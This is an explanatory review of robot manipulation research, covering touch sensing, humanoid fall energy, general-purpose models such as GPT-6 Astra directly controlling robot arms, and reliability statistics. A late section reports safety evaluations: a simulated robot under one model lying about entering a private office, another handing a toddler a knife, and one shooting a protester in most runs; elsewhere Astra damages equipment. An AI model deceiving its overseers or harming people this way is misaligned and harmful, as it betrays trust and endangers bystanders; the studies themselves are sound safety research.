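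PACE predicts one second of movement at a time, and touch affects it in three ways. It keeps a smoothed record $\bar{w}$ of the touch reading $w$:

$$\bar{w}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{w}_{t-1} + \alpha\, w_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this changes slowly and indicates the stage the insertion has reached. A second part of the network looks for sudden changes, such as a pin hitting a rim, and corrects the first quarter-second of the predicted movement $A$:

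$$A_{\text{corrected}} = A + g \odot R$$

Here $R$ is the learned correction, and $g$ is a set of values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of it to apply to each part of the movement. During training, the network also has to predict how the touch readings will change. Removing the sudden corrections lowered the average the most, to 66.7%.

This is close to Brooks's suggestion of a plan that touch adjusts. It also supports his point that the form of the signal matters, since the same sensor gave 46% or 91% depending on how the network used it. But the researchers needed only a small addition to an existing kind of policy, so a good form for touch may be easier to find than he implied.

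The same experiments bear on whether robots need touch-sensitive skin. On the two-pin plug and the key, PACE succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with fingertip touch, 90.0% with a force-torque sensor and 88.3% with motor currents alone. Brooks told one reader that the motors can't do all the sensing and that some of it has to be in the contact surface. Motor currents seem to supply most of the information a robot needs when it holds a rigid object firmly, but they would not help it find keys in a bag.

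Brooks was right about the demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues turned off the device that let operators feel the robot's forces, the operators succeeded less than 30% of the time on every task except the two-pin plug. A policy trained on their successful two-pin demonstrations succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 29 for a policy trained on demonstrations by operators who could feel the contact. The force feedback may also have put the camera-only policies at a disadvantage, because they had to copy operators who were reacting to forces that no image showed.

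Other studies found smaller gains:

| Study | Task | Without touch or force | With touch or force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five kinds of key, plug and connector | 10–19% | 39–46%, or 90.7% with PACE |
| *ContactDP* | Three connectors | 40.0–70.4% | 87.4–93.2% with force, 95.8–100% with touch as well |
| *FELT* | Tube, cup, eraser and peg tasks | 36 of 80 | 50 of 80 |

In *ContactDP* (2026), force alone gave most of the improvement. *FELT* (2026) replaced the touch readings with zeros in a policy trained with touch. The policy then succeeded 29 times in 80, fewer than the policy that had never had touch. A robot that relies on a fingertip sensor may therefore do worse after the sensor breaks than one without a sensor.

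Some properties of an object are invisible even with a perfect view. One test in *TAP-VLA* (2026) required a robot to tell medicine bottles apart by a property such as mass. TAP-VLA draws the touch forces onto the camera image before the image is given to a vision-language-action model. It succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, while three other policies, including two that used touch, did no better than guessing.

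### How far cameras alone have got

Brooks supported his case by citing his colleague Benjie Holson, who had written that robots trained on demonstrations had no sense of touch, could do little more with their hands than open and close them, and were precise to only about 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson proposed 15 household challenges that he thought would push robots past those limits, including using a key and spreading peanut butter.

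Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had robots doing most of these tasks without any force sensing. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its π0.6 model on under nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks. Its robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. A vision-language model with the same fine-tuning but no earlier robot training completed none of the tasks.

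In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He said a wrist camera lets the robot see forces indirectly. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife bends and the bread squashes, and a network can learn how much squashing is right. This works when something soft is in view, but a hard plug in a hard socket deforms very little. Holson has since set harder challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, such as catching a thrown egg.

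These results refute the claim that a robot needs touch to use a key. But the average success rate was 52%, and Holson said that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might have made the robots fail. In the PACE experiments, camera-only policies inserted a key in 4 to 6 of 30 attempts after much less preparation. Touch therefore seems to matter most for reliability in tasks like these. More video may also raise the success rate, though Holson estimates that each step toward working in new conditions takes ten times as much data.

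The gripper also limited Physical Intelligence's robots. It was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a metal tool, and a better network would not have solved either problem.

### Whether general-purpose models understand touch

In October 2026 several groups tested whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, could use touch without any training on it. Gel sensors output pictures, which Astra already accepts. If Astra can use these pictures, touch data may not need the specially designed form that Brooks thinks it lacks.

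*GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra a few demonstrations of each simulated task, then let it command the robot. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had Astra turn 40 expert demonstrations per task into written advice and example touch images. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared touch readings shown as images with readings written as force values. *TacZero* (Tanaka, 2026) tested a physical arm on putting a cylinder into a hole and reduced all the touch readings to three numbers.

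| Study | Test | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight simulated UniVTAC tasks | 76.3% | 93.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eleven simulated OpenViTac tasks | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated tube insertion | 31% | 99% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Five simulated UniVTAC tasks | 14% | 30% as images, 50% as text, 48% as both |
| Tanaka | Physical peg insertion | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 as numbers, 11 of 20 as arrows on the image |

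Astra can clearly use touch. In one simulated task, it had to pull out a stuck key. When it detected resistance, it stopped pulling, relieved the twist and tried a slightly different angle. Touch raised its success rate on that task from 30% to 90%. However, it does not always beat policies trained with touch. Despite their paper's title, Wang and colleagues report an average of 93.8% for Astra across five tasks and 96.2% for the best trained policy.

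The results also depend heavily on how researchers present the signal. Astra did better in Zhou and colleagues' tests when forces were written out than when touch was shown as images, and better in Tanaka's with numbers than with arrows. Tanaka's evidence is thin, because with 20 trials per condition, chance would produce a gap as large as 15 to 10 about one time in five. Still, the pattern gives Brooks some support, since a general-purpose model does not make good use of touch data in every form.

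Astra's weakest result was on the task that most required touch. It sorted blocks by weight correctly 50% of the time with cameras alone and 40% with touch added, while the best policy trained for such tasks scored 89%. Yang and colleagues found that Astra sometimes judged a heavy block to be light because the touch sensor's gel deformed only slightly. Touch improved Astra's score on 6 of their 19 tasks, left 9 unchanged and lowered 4. However, most tasks had only ten scenes, so a single scene could shift a score by 10 points.

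Some tasks meant to test touch did not require it. In one, robots were supposed to judge an object's roughness by feel, but Astra could see the ridges on the surface and scored 100% without touch. This undermines the benchmark as a measure of touch and shows that cameras reveal more than the task designers assumed.

Astra is also slow. In Tanaka's trials, an insertion took nearly six minutes on average, most of it spent waiting for the model, and cost about $23 in fees. The arm could not respond if the force jumped mid-movement. In some failed trials, Astra's output indicated that the peg had reached the bottom when it had jammed partway. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. Astra also scores poorly on precise work in general, so better touch input would remove only part of the difficulty. Tanaka suggests using a separate controller for quick reactions, similar to how PACE corrects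 its movements.

### Falling humanoids

Brooks also objects to full-size humanoids that walk on two legs, even if they become dexterous. When such a robot starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into its legs to recover. If it falls anyway, its legs are moving fast and can badly hurt anyone in the way. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

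Small humanoids are misleadingly safe. Doubling a robot's length, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks says the energy needed to balance it goes up by the same factor. For a fall, even that is too low, because the energy released is

$$E = mgh$$

and the height $h$ of the robot's centre of mass doubles too. Figure's humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and stands 5 feet 8 inches tall, according to Future Timeline (2025). If its centre of mass is about 85 centimetres up, a fall to the floor releases about 500 joules. A half-size copy would release about 31 joules, a sixteenth as much.

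A reader asked why the robot could not cut power to its motors when it detected a fall. Brooks answered that the limbs would keep the speed they already had, and a heavy machine would still fall on somebody. Most walking robots also fall if they lose power. A robot on wheels avoids much of this. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in the argument, and Holson, who also favours wheels, works with him.

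Part of Brooks's explanation is out of date. He wrote that learned walking relies on a very stiff body, but in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), the roboticist Sangbae Kim credits springy, controllable motors with making learned walking practical. With conventional motors, Kim said, the robot breaks whenever a movement goes wrong. Springier joints and the soft textiles that cover Figure's robot soften the blow of a moving limb, but they don't reduce the weight of a falling body. Figure's robot is also 9% lighter than its predecessor, which reduces the energy of a fall by only about 9%.

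Digit, the humanoid from Agility Robotics, works in an enclosed area away from people, as many industrial robots do, and the industry is extending its safety standards to cover humanoids. A commenter who spoke for Digit's makers called 24 months a conservative estimate for a Digit that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting, which would mean about autumn 2027. Brooks doubted the timetable. He had once been too close to a Digit when it fell and had not gone near a walking one since.

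An enclosure solves the problem in a factory but not in a home, where a robot would have to work beside children or help an elderly person out of bed. Holson thinks the makers' general plan is to build a robot so valuable that society tolerates the danger, as it does with cars.

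## General-purpose AI models controlling robots directly

The touch experiments with GPT-6 Astra were part of a burst of research in autumn 2026 in which roboticists connected general-purpose AI models to robots and let the models choose the movements. Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple call a general-purpose model that commands a robot directly, step by step during the task, an agentic manipulation policy. The model is not fine-tuned for the robot or the task. Software around the model, called the harness, supplies camera images and turns the model's commands into motion.

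A few months earlier, direct control by general-purpose models hardly worked. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) described how several language models had controlled simulated and real robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts on 40 simulated household tasks.

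### Look, reason, move, look again

With Apple's harness, AMP1, the model handles the same mug-and-shelf task by writing short pieces of Python code, which the harness runs. The first piece fetches the instruction and displays the camera images. If the cameras measure distance, the harness also groups the measured points into objects and lists each one's position and size. The model has to check that list against the images, because the grouping software sometimes merges two objects that touch.

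The model then reasons in words, for instance that the handle faces away from the arm and the rim would be easier to grip. Next it writes code for one short motion, as a list of waypoints. Each waypoint gives a position and orientation for the gripper, an arrival time, and whether the fingers should be open. The harness fills in the path from one position $p_{i-1}$ to the next, $p_i$:

$$p(t) = p_{i-1} + \sigma(u)\,(p_i - p_{i-1}), \qquad \sigma(u) = 10u^3 - 15u^4 + 6u^5$$

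Here $u$ runs from 0 to 1 over the time allowed, and $\sigma$ makes the gripper start and stop gently. If the gripper has two seconds to descend 20 centimetres to the mug, it covers about 2 centimetres in the first half-second and 10 in the first second.

For every moment on the path, the harness works out the joint angles that put the gripper in position. If the arm can't reach some point or a joint would have to turn too fast, the harness rejects the whole motion and returns the reason so that the model can fix the plan. The harness doesn't choose the grip or decide where to let go. When the arm stops, the model requests new images. If the gripper closed without grasping the object, the model can compare where the gripper went with where it should have gone, and correct the next attempt. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a simulated task took about 35 calls to the model on average.

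A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images directly into movement without reasoning first. It reacts faster, but it often keeps attempting an impossible grasp until time runs out.

Researchers had already used language models with robots in two more limited ways. In the first, the model breaks a job into steps and other software performs each one, so the robot can do only what that software can do. Google's SayCan of 2022, described in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), split a job like cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag. In the second, the model writes the whole control program beforehand. The program can check sensors and, for example, try again if the robot's fingers are empty, but the model takes no further part once the program starts. If a mug is wedged behind a saucepan and the program has no instructions for that, the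 robot fails.

### Apple's results

Apple published its study in November 2026. On the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Opus 5.5, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA. Vague instructions lowered AMP1's score by at most three points, whereas they had cut the specialist policies' scores by a third to a half. On the 95 tasks without faults in their set-up or scoring, AMP1 succeeded in 914 of 950 attempts with Argon. AMP1 also scored 95.2% on LIBERO-PRO, where a fine-tuned π0.5 had scored 34.9%.

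However, the simulator made the task easier by pausing while the model reasoned and by providing exact distance readings and camera positions. In the physical trials, the measurements were no longer exact, but thinking time still did not count toward the limit of five minutes of movement per trial.

In those trials, AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, compared with 49 for FLUX 3 Action and 30 for π0.5. It completed ten of the twelve tasks on all nine attempts, including those with the lemons and the orange, which both specialist models had failed. In two of its four failures, some cubes missed the plate during pouring, and in the other two, a bowl rolled off the table.

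The comparison slightly favoured AMP1, which could clear the controller errors that ended a specialist's trial. When Bagherieh and colleagues removed this advantage, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 trials. This is a fairer figure to compare with the specialists' 49 and 30, and it is still nearly double the higher one.

AMP1 was much slower, averaging 280 seconds per success, against 44 for FLUX 3 Action and 62 for π0.5. These averages cover different mixes of tasks, because each includes only that system's successes, and AMP1 completed long jobs that the others never finished. On the one job that all three completed every time, putting a cube and a banana in a bowl, AMP1 took 182 seconds and the specialists took 26 and 30. AMP1's arm moved for only 44 of its 182 seconds and spent the rest waiting for the model.

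It is hard to imagine a VLA doing some of what the robot did with the waiting time. In one case, the robot was told to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on top of a bin, too wide to grip and with no edge to get a finger under. The robot slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge so that it landed on the plate. In another, a mustard bottle stood about 4 centimetres out of reach, and the robot tipped it closer with a wooden spoon. In a third, it searched for a hidden block by moving the things large enough to hide it. Apple supplied no routines for pushing, searching or using tools.

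AMP1 had more sensor information than the specialists, which normally work from colour images alone. When Opus 5.5 was also limited to colour images, it still succeeded in 75.8% of attempts on RoboLab-120. It needed more calls, 53.5 per attempt, partly because it first had to work out where the cameras were. It moved the wrist camera to several known positions, photographed the scene and calculated where the camera was mounted on the hand. In a classical pipeline, an engineer does this calibration beforehand.

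### How much depends on the model

Bagherieh and colleagues ran 13 models through the same harness. Some of the results on RoboLab-120 were:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the best open-weight model | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, an older one | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.8% |

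When the researchers added ready-made routines for grasping and placing, the six weakest models improved, one of them by 17.6 points, and the four strongest got worse. The routines sometimes fail, and they retry without showing the model what went wrong. They still help weak models, whose own grasps are even worse, but they prevent strong models from detecting and correcting the errors.

The Apple team concluded that the model matters far more than the harness. Their changes to their own harness support this, but their comparison with Nvidia's Astranomy system suggests otherwise. With Opus 5.5, Astranomy scored 25.3% on a 30-task subset of RoboLab-120, while AMP1 scored 84.7% with the same model on the same tasks. That gap is wider than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5. Astranomy requested one small movement at a time and did not let the model run code. It scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120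 with GPT-6 Astra, but that result also depended on the software around the model. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that it came from running Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that generating the actions directly gave 66.3%.

### Learning by keeping notes

AMP1 did far worse on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated jobs for a pair of arms. Some need precision or many steps, and some require the robot to remember what it has seen. Without practice, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 26.4% of attempts.

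Apple then gave the model a folder whose contents were kept between attempts. The model made up to 48 practice attempts at each task, in batches of four, on layouts that were not used in the final test. The only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. After each batch, the model compared the records of successes and failures and saved any notes and code it found useful. Its weights never changed. One task was to pick up a Mahjong tile and stand it at the end of a row, and the model was not told that the tile had to be the right way up. It worked out this rule by comparing the final images of a failed attempt and a successful one, and wrote it down. Its success rate on that task rose from 10% to 100%.

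Across all 42 tasks, the success rate rose to 84.1%, compared with 68.9% for the best entry on the public leaderboard. But Bagherieh and colleagues ran the whole practice procedure five times for each task and evaluated only the run that had done best on a separate set of layouts. They used fresh layouts for the final score, so it fairly measures how well the chosen notes worked, but a user who practised once would probably get a lower score. Five runs can also take up to 240 practice attempts per task, all in a simulator that resets the scene after each attempt, which a person would have to do in a real kitchen.

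In a smaller experiment, closer to what a household robot could manage, the model tried each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only general lessons. Its success rate over all the tasks reached 57.6%, and it also improved on tasks it had not yet tried. Much of what it recorded was about the robot itself, such as its reach and how to judge distance without a depth camera. The result comes from a single run in one order, so the exact figure could easily change.

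### What GPT-6 Astra could and couldn't do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week, Williams reports, an OpenAI robotics employee had it use a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and other people soon posted their own videos.

Zhang and colleagues ran the first full benchmark, on RoboDojo. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, while the best of the 40 specialist policies on the public leaderboard scored 19.34%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same harness, so the ability was new. Unlike the specialists, Astra received written descriptions of how each task was scored.

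The average hides a strange profile:

| Task | Astra | Best of the 40 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |

Astra did well on tasks where the main difficulty was understanding the job, but badly on those that required difficult movements. It succeeded 4% of the time on the benchmark's precision tasks, compared with about 20% for the best specialist. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for the next block. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real arms, but stopped after 33 recorded trials because it kept commanding unsafe movements and had damaged the equipment.

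Part of the weakness came from the harness. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) started from the same software but let the model keep every image from the attempt, instead of the last two sets, and cut each motion off after 0.8 seconds so that the model could check new images before moving again. Those two changes roughly doubled the precision score, from 12.7 to 25.0 out of 100, about level with the best specialist on the leaderboard at the time. Estimating distance from the colour images and letting the model calculate coordinates in code helped further. The overall score, which gives partial credit, rose from 29.7 to 50.3, and the success rate from 22.5% to 43.3%. Most attempts still failed, mostly in ways specific to a single task.

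*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) investigated why a model with so little robot training can control robots. In its tests, Astra scored 83.3% on RoboLab-120 and succeeded in 15 of 20 physical trials. Astra did better when it only had to name the gripper's final position and left ordinary software to move it there than when it had to produce joint angles or a frame-by-frame path. When the researchers asked Astra where objects were, without any robot involved, its errors were about as large as the distance by which the gripper missed in failed grasps. So Astra seems to succeed mainly by judging where objects are, and to fail when it misjudges their positions.

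The image-quality results fit this. On a 20-task subset, enlarging the pictures from 224 to 640 pixels across raised the success rate from 65% to 83%. If a picture spans 1.2 metres of table, each pixel covers about 5 millimetres at the smaller size and 2 at the larger, which matters when a gripper is closing on the rim of a bowl. Removing the wrist camera cut the rate from 65% to 30%.

Controlling hands with fingers was much harder. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra averaged 16.6 out of 100 for progress on ten tasks when it controlled simulated five-fingered hands directly, compared with 44.2 for a π0.5 model trained on those tasks. The pair scored 61.6 when Astra instead reviewed the movements π0.5 proposed and corrected some of them, changing only about 12% of the steps. On simple pick-and-place tasks, Astra succeeded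 in 49 of 50 attempts without π0.5.

Walking was even harder. Galbot's researchers gave Astra five tries at steering a simulated body through an obstacle course, and it never reached the goal. When a pretrained controller handled a humanoid's balance and gait, Astra beat earlier methods on 13 of 30 tasks.

### OpenAI's second robotics team

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its second stand-alone robotics team. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, and the applied and hardware staff joined the product organisation run by Greg Brockman.

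OpenAI presented this as a merger that would speed up the work. Its spokesperson said that researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robot control on models like Sora, which generates video, but then found that general-purpose models could control robots directly. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University, who had heard about the change beforehand, told Fortune that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem", much as one general model now serves programmers and lawyers.

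The other explanation for the reorganisation is money. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and may list on the stock market in early 2027. Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests", and Sora was one of the projects dropped. 宋 points out that OpenAI habitually folds even projects that seem promising into its main work once a general model looks likely to cover the same ground. The reorganisation came 166 days after Altman publicly launched the team with 19 vacancies, though Shao dates the team itself to 2024.

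OpenAI evidently disbanded its robotics team suddenly. It had booked a stand at a robot-learning conference in Austin that week and left it empty. In September it was offering some robotics staff base salaries of up to $500,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), and at the start of the year its San Francisco laboratory for recording robot data had about 100 workers and plans for a second site. 钟 (2026) reports in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* that an OpenAI engineer said robotics work continued and 15 robotics jobs were still open. The company had more than 800 vacancies in all.

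None of this shows which explanation is right, and both could be true. The haste fits the company's account, because Astra was only ten weeks old, but it also fits the financial one. What OpenAI does with the data laboratory would be better evidence, because a company that believed its general models had already learned enough about movement would have little reason to pay people to record more of it.

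OpenAI gave up on robots in 2020 because it lacked data comparable to the text used to train its language models. In 2026, it dissolved a robotics team because successors to those models had begun to control robots.

### Delay, cost and remote computers

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists three reasons researchers used to give for not letting language models control robots directly: the models responded too slowly, had poor spatial sense, and did not understand physical cause and effect. The autumn's results have seriously weakened the last two objections, at least for stationary objects. Slowness remains the strongest objection. In one of Galbot's walking runs, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total, and the researchers had to pause the simulated physics while they waited.

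A slow model also cannot react to changes between calls. AMP1 cannot revise a motion while the arm is carrying it out, so a glass that starts to slip will hit the floor long before the next call. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their tests mostly involved scenes in which nothing else moved.

They reply that speeding up a capable system should be easier than improving the abilities of a fast one. They cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year, but waiting time need not fall as quickly as cost. Even if waiting time fell tenfold, the average physical task would still take about 90 seconds, because the arm itself moves for 69 of the present 280 seconds. FLUX 3 Action averaged 44 seconds on the tasks it could do.

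They also suggest saving code for reuse, which cut the number of calls by about a third in their RoboDojo experiments, and planning the next motion while the current one runs. Planning during motion did not help Wu and colleagues. Astra had trouble anticipating where the arm would be, and it succeeded in 31 of 60 attempts, compared with 35 without planning during motion. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the attempts with planning during motion also took longer.

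*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed and price of nine models controlling the same physical two-armed robot. The models attempted six RoboDojo tasks, with 20 attempts at each and a limit of 40 actions. The paper divided tasks into stages, such as getting the first of three objects into a safe. The fastest set-up, a premium version of Astra, finished a stage every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 per stage. The cheapest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost $0.38 per stage but took over four minutes. Gemini 4 Argon took so long to answer that an arm held out in mid-air sometimes overheated and ended the trial.

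The best version of JustRUA cost at least $12.53 per attempt, or roughly $29 per completed job once failed attempts are included.

Most of these models are also far too large to run on a robot. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that factories cannot accept a robot that depends on a distant data centre and a network connection for control. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably need a small local model for when the connection drops.

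Isola sees an advantage in running the intelligence remotely, because any connected machine can use it without new hardware and every improvement reaches all of them at once. He adds that the connection could also let in hackers. Apple's researchers ran the open-weight models on their own servers, and the best of these scored 64.9% on RoboLab-120, compared with 51.0% for the best learned policy on the leaderboard. A factory could do the same and need no outside network, although it would still need a server and would have to wait for the model's responses.

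The physical evidence is mixed on the complaint that success in simulation seldom carries over to real equipment. Apple's 96% came from tasks its own team had chosen, at a fixed table. In the trials by Leet and colleagues, the best model averaged 48.4% with credit for partial progress, and complete successes were fairly rare. Models usually identified the right next step but ran out of actions, or did something they couldn't undo, like bumping the safe shut or shooting a pen cap out of reach. No model stood both bottles upright in any of 180 attempts.

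Leet and colleagues calculate that the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The early part of that rise is real, since the weakest models they tested were only a few months older than the strongest. But the score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. One more doubling would bring it to about 97%, and the last failures are usually the hardest to remove.

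### Safe in text, dangerous in a simulated room

A general-purpose model that controls a robot already has broad knowledge and has been trained to behave well. In December 2026 Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested whether that training in good behaviour carries over to controlling a robot. They tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with each model controlling a simulated robot.

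The models nearly always behaved well in written scenarios, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and did things they would have rejected in writing. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another situation, Claude Fable 5.1, a far more capable model, entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected it had gone in. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often a household robot would do these things.

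Better perception might stop a model from handing over the knife, but it would not stop a model from lying about a room it knew it had entered. The AMP1 results suggest that perception improves quickly from one model to the next. The experiments also show that a model can be bad at robotics and still dangerous, since carrying a knife across a room takes little skill.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a harsher simulation, in which a robot that happened to be carrying a gun had to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs under GPT-5.6, the robot shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. It never shot anyone under Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The RoboHarm benchmark tested two general-purpose models and one specialist policy on five hazardous tasks, using real robot arms. According to Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab,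 burn and poison* (2026), the 300 trials produced 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. The newsletter concludes that the machine needs physical limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. Leet and colleagues built in two such limits, on how far the arms could reach and how far they could move in a single action.

### Earlier arguments that look weaker now

Of the critics' arguments, the one about the data gap has weakened the most. Goldberg arrived at 100,000 years by assuming that a robot needs about as much robot data as a language model needs text. AMP1 beat the leading specialists without any demonstrations of its tasks, so much of the knowledge a robot needs evidently comes from other sources. The gap has not vanished, though, because Vedder noted that Astra's pretraining included some robot recordings, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its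 skill came from them.

The strong form of LeCun's view, that the methods behind language models do not carry over to robots, is also harder to defend. He could still answer that a robot that needs three and a half minutes of processing to do one minute of work is not yet useful, and he would be right on present evidence.

Moravec's example of a chess computer that needed an unreliable robot to move its pieces is also dated. In one of Apple's demonstrations, the arm played out a winning position in chess and then put the pieces away in drawers. Apple gives no success rate for this demonstration, though, and chess pieces are easy to grasp. These models still fail at the kinds of tasks Moravec would have picked, such as pouring, stacking and inserting.

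The optimists' case for end-to-end learning has weakened too. AMP1 looks much like the pipeline that deep learning was supposed to replace. Conventional software groups the points into objects, computes the joint angles and drives the motors, and the neural network makes the decisions in between. Agentic policies are weakest at tight fits like the shape-sorting cube of 2015, so the case for end-to-end training may still hold for such tasks while weakening for ordinary picking and placing.

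The results are more awkward for the makers of VLAs, who expected enough robot data to produce generality. General-purpose models now cope better with unfamiliar instructions than the robot models tested against them. However, Apple did not test the newer π0.7, and Galbot's experiments show that specialist models can still help. On ten of the harder RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts when working alone and 24 of 50 when it could accept or correct movements proposed by π0.5. With this help, π0.5 supplied 86% of the motion.

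## From success rates to dependable work

Three very different robot systems have reached a 96% success rate. Google's QT-Opt did so in 2018 when grasping new objects from a bin. Apple's AMP1 did so in 108 physical trials in 2026. In November 2026, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 did so with car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

A success rate alone can't show how long a robot will keep working before it needs help.

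### How often a 96% robot fails

If each attempt takes a time $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, then

$$\text{mean time between failures} = \frac{c}{1-s}$$

A station that handles 600 items an hour with a 96% success rate fails 24 times an hour. A robot that does one chore an hour at the same success rate fails about once in 25 hours. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, the station would have to get 4,799 of its 4,800 items right, a success rate of 99.98%. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

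Jobs with several steps are harder still. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 96% of the time, the whole job succeeds

$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$$

or about 66% of the time. Loading thirty things into a dishwasher at the same rate works without a slip only 29% of the time. To complete ten steps 99% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step, so it has to cut its failures at each step from 4 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

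These calculations assume that the robot never corrects a mistake. If it notices and corrects nine in ten mistakes, its 4% failure rate per step falls to 0.4%, and it completes the ten-step job 96% of the time. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a set of tests on a low-cost arm, therefore reports both a success rate and a recovery rate, which measures how well a policy continues after an error partway through. Recovery only helps with errors that the robot can detect and undo, though, and it cannot undo breaking a glass.

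### What a small trial can show

AMP1 failed 4 times in 108 physical trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate from roughly 1% to 9%. About one set of 108 trials in 40 would have 4 or fewer failures if the true rate were 9%, and about one in 40 would have 4 or more if it were 1%. At 600 items an hour, this range means between 6 and about 55 failures an hour.

A perfect score also leaves a lot of room. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the true failure rate. Setting that chance to 5% gives a rule of thumb:

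$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A robot that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. AMP1 succeeded on all nine attempts at each of ten tasks, out of twelve, but its failure rate on any one of those ten could still be as high as 28%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 successes in a row. At AMP1's average of 280 seconds per success, that would require almost ten days of continuous operation.

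Even this is optimistic, because it treats each attempt as an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet later. Nine attempts at one table on one afternoon share the same lighting and camera position. More attempts at that table would make the estimate more precise only for that table.

Comparing two robots can take more attempts than measuring one. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, calculates that telling apart two policies whose success rates differ by five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 paired attempts for each object, if the test only records success or failure. *PhAIL* also surveys 13 recent papers and finds that 10 to 20 attempts per condition were typical and that none gave a margin of error. The Toyota Research Institute's blinded comparison, with 50 to 200 attempts per condition, was an exception. Large differences take far fewer attempts to detect. AMP1's 104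 successes against 49 for the better specialist policy can't be luck, though the comparison was uneven in other ways.

### How to read a demonstration

A robot video usually shows a single trial, chosen by its makers. If a robot has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the team films a hundred attempts, there is a 63% chance of getting at least one success to publish. Newman points to a very impressive recent demonstration with a suspicious number of camera cuts. Newman puts more trust in events like the World Humanoid Robot Games, where makers can't choose which attempt people see. The handful of videos Newman watched from the games showed some impressive feats and a lot of spectacular failures.

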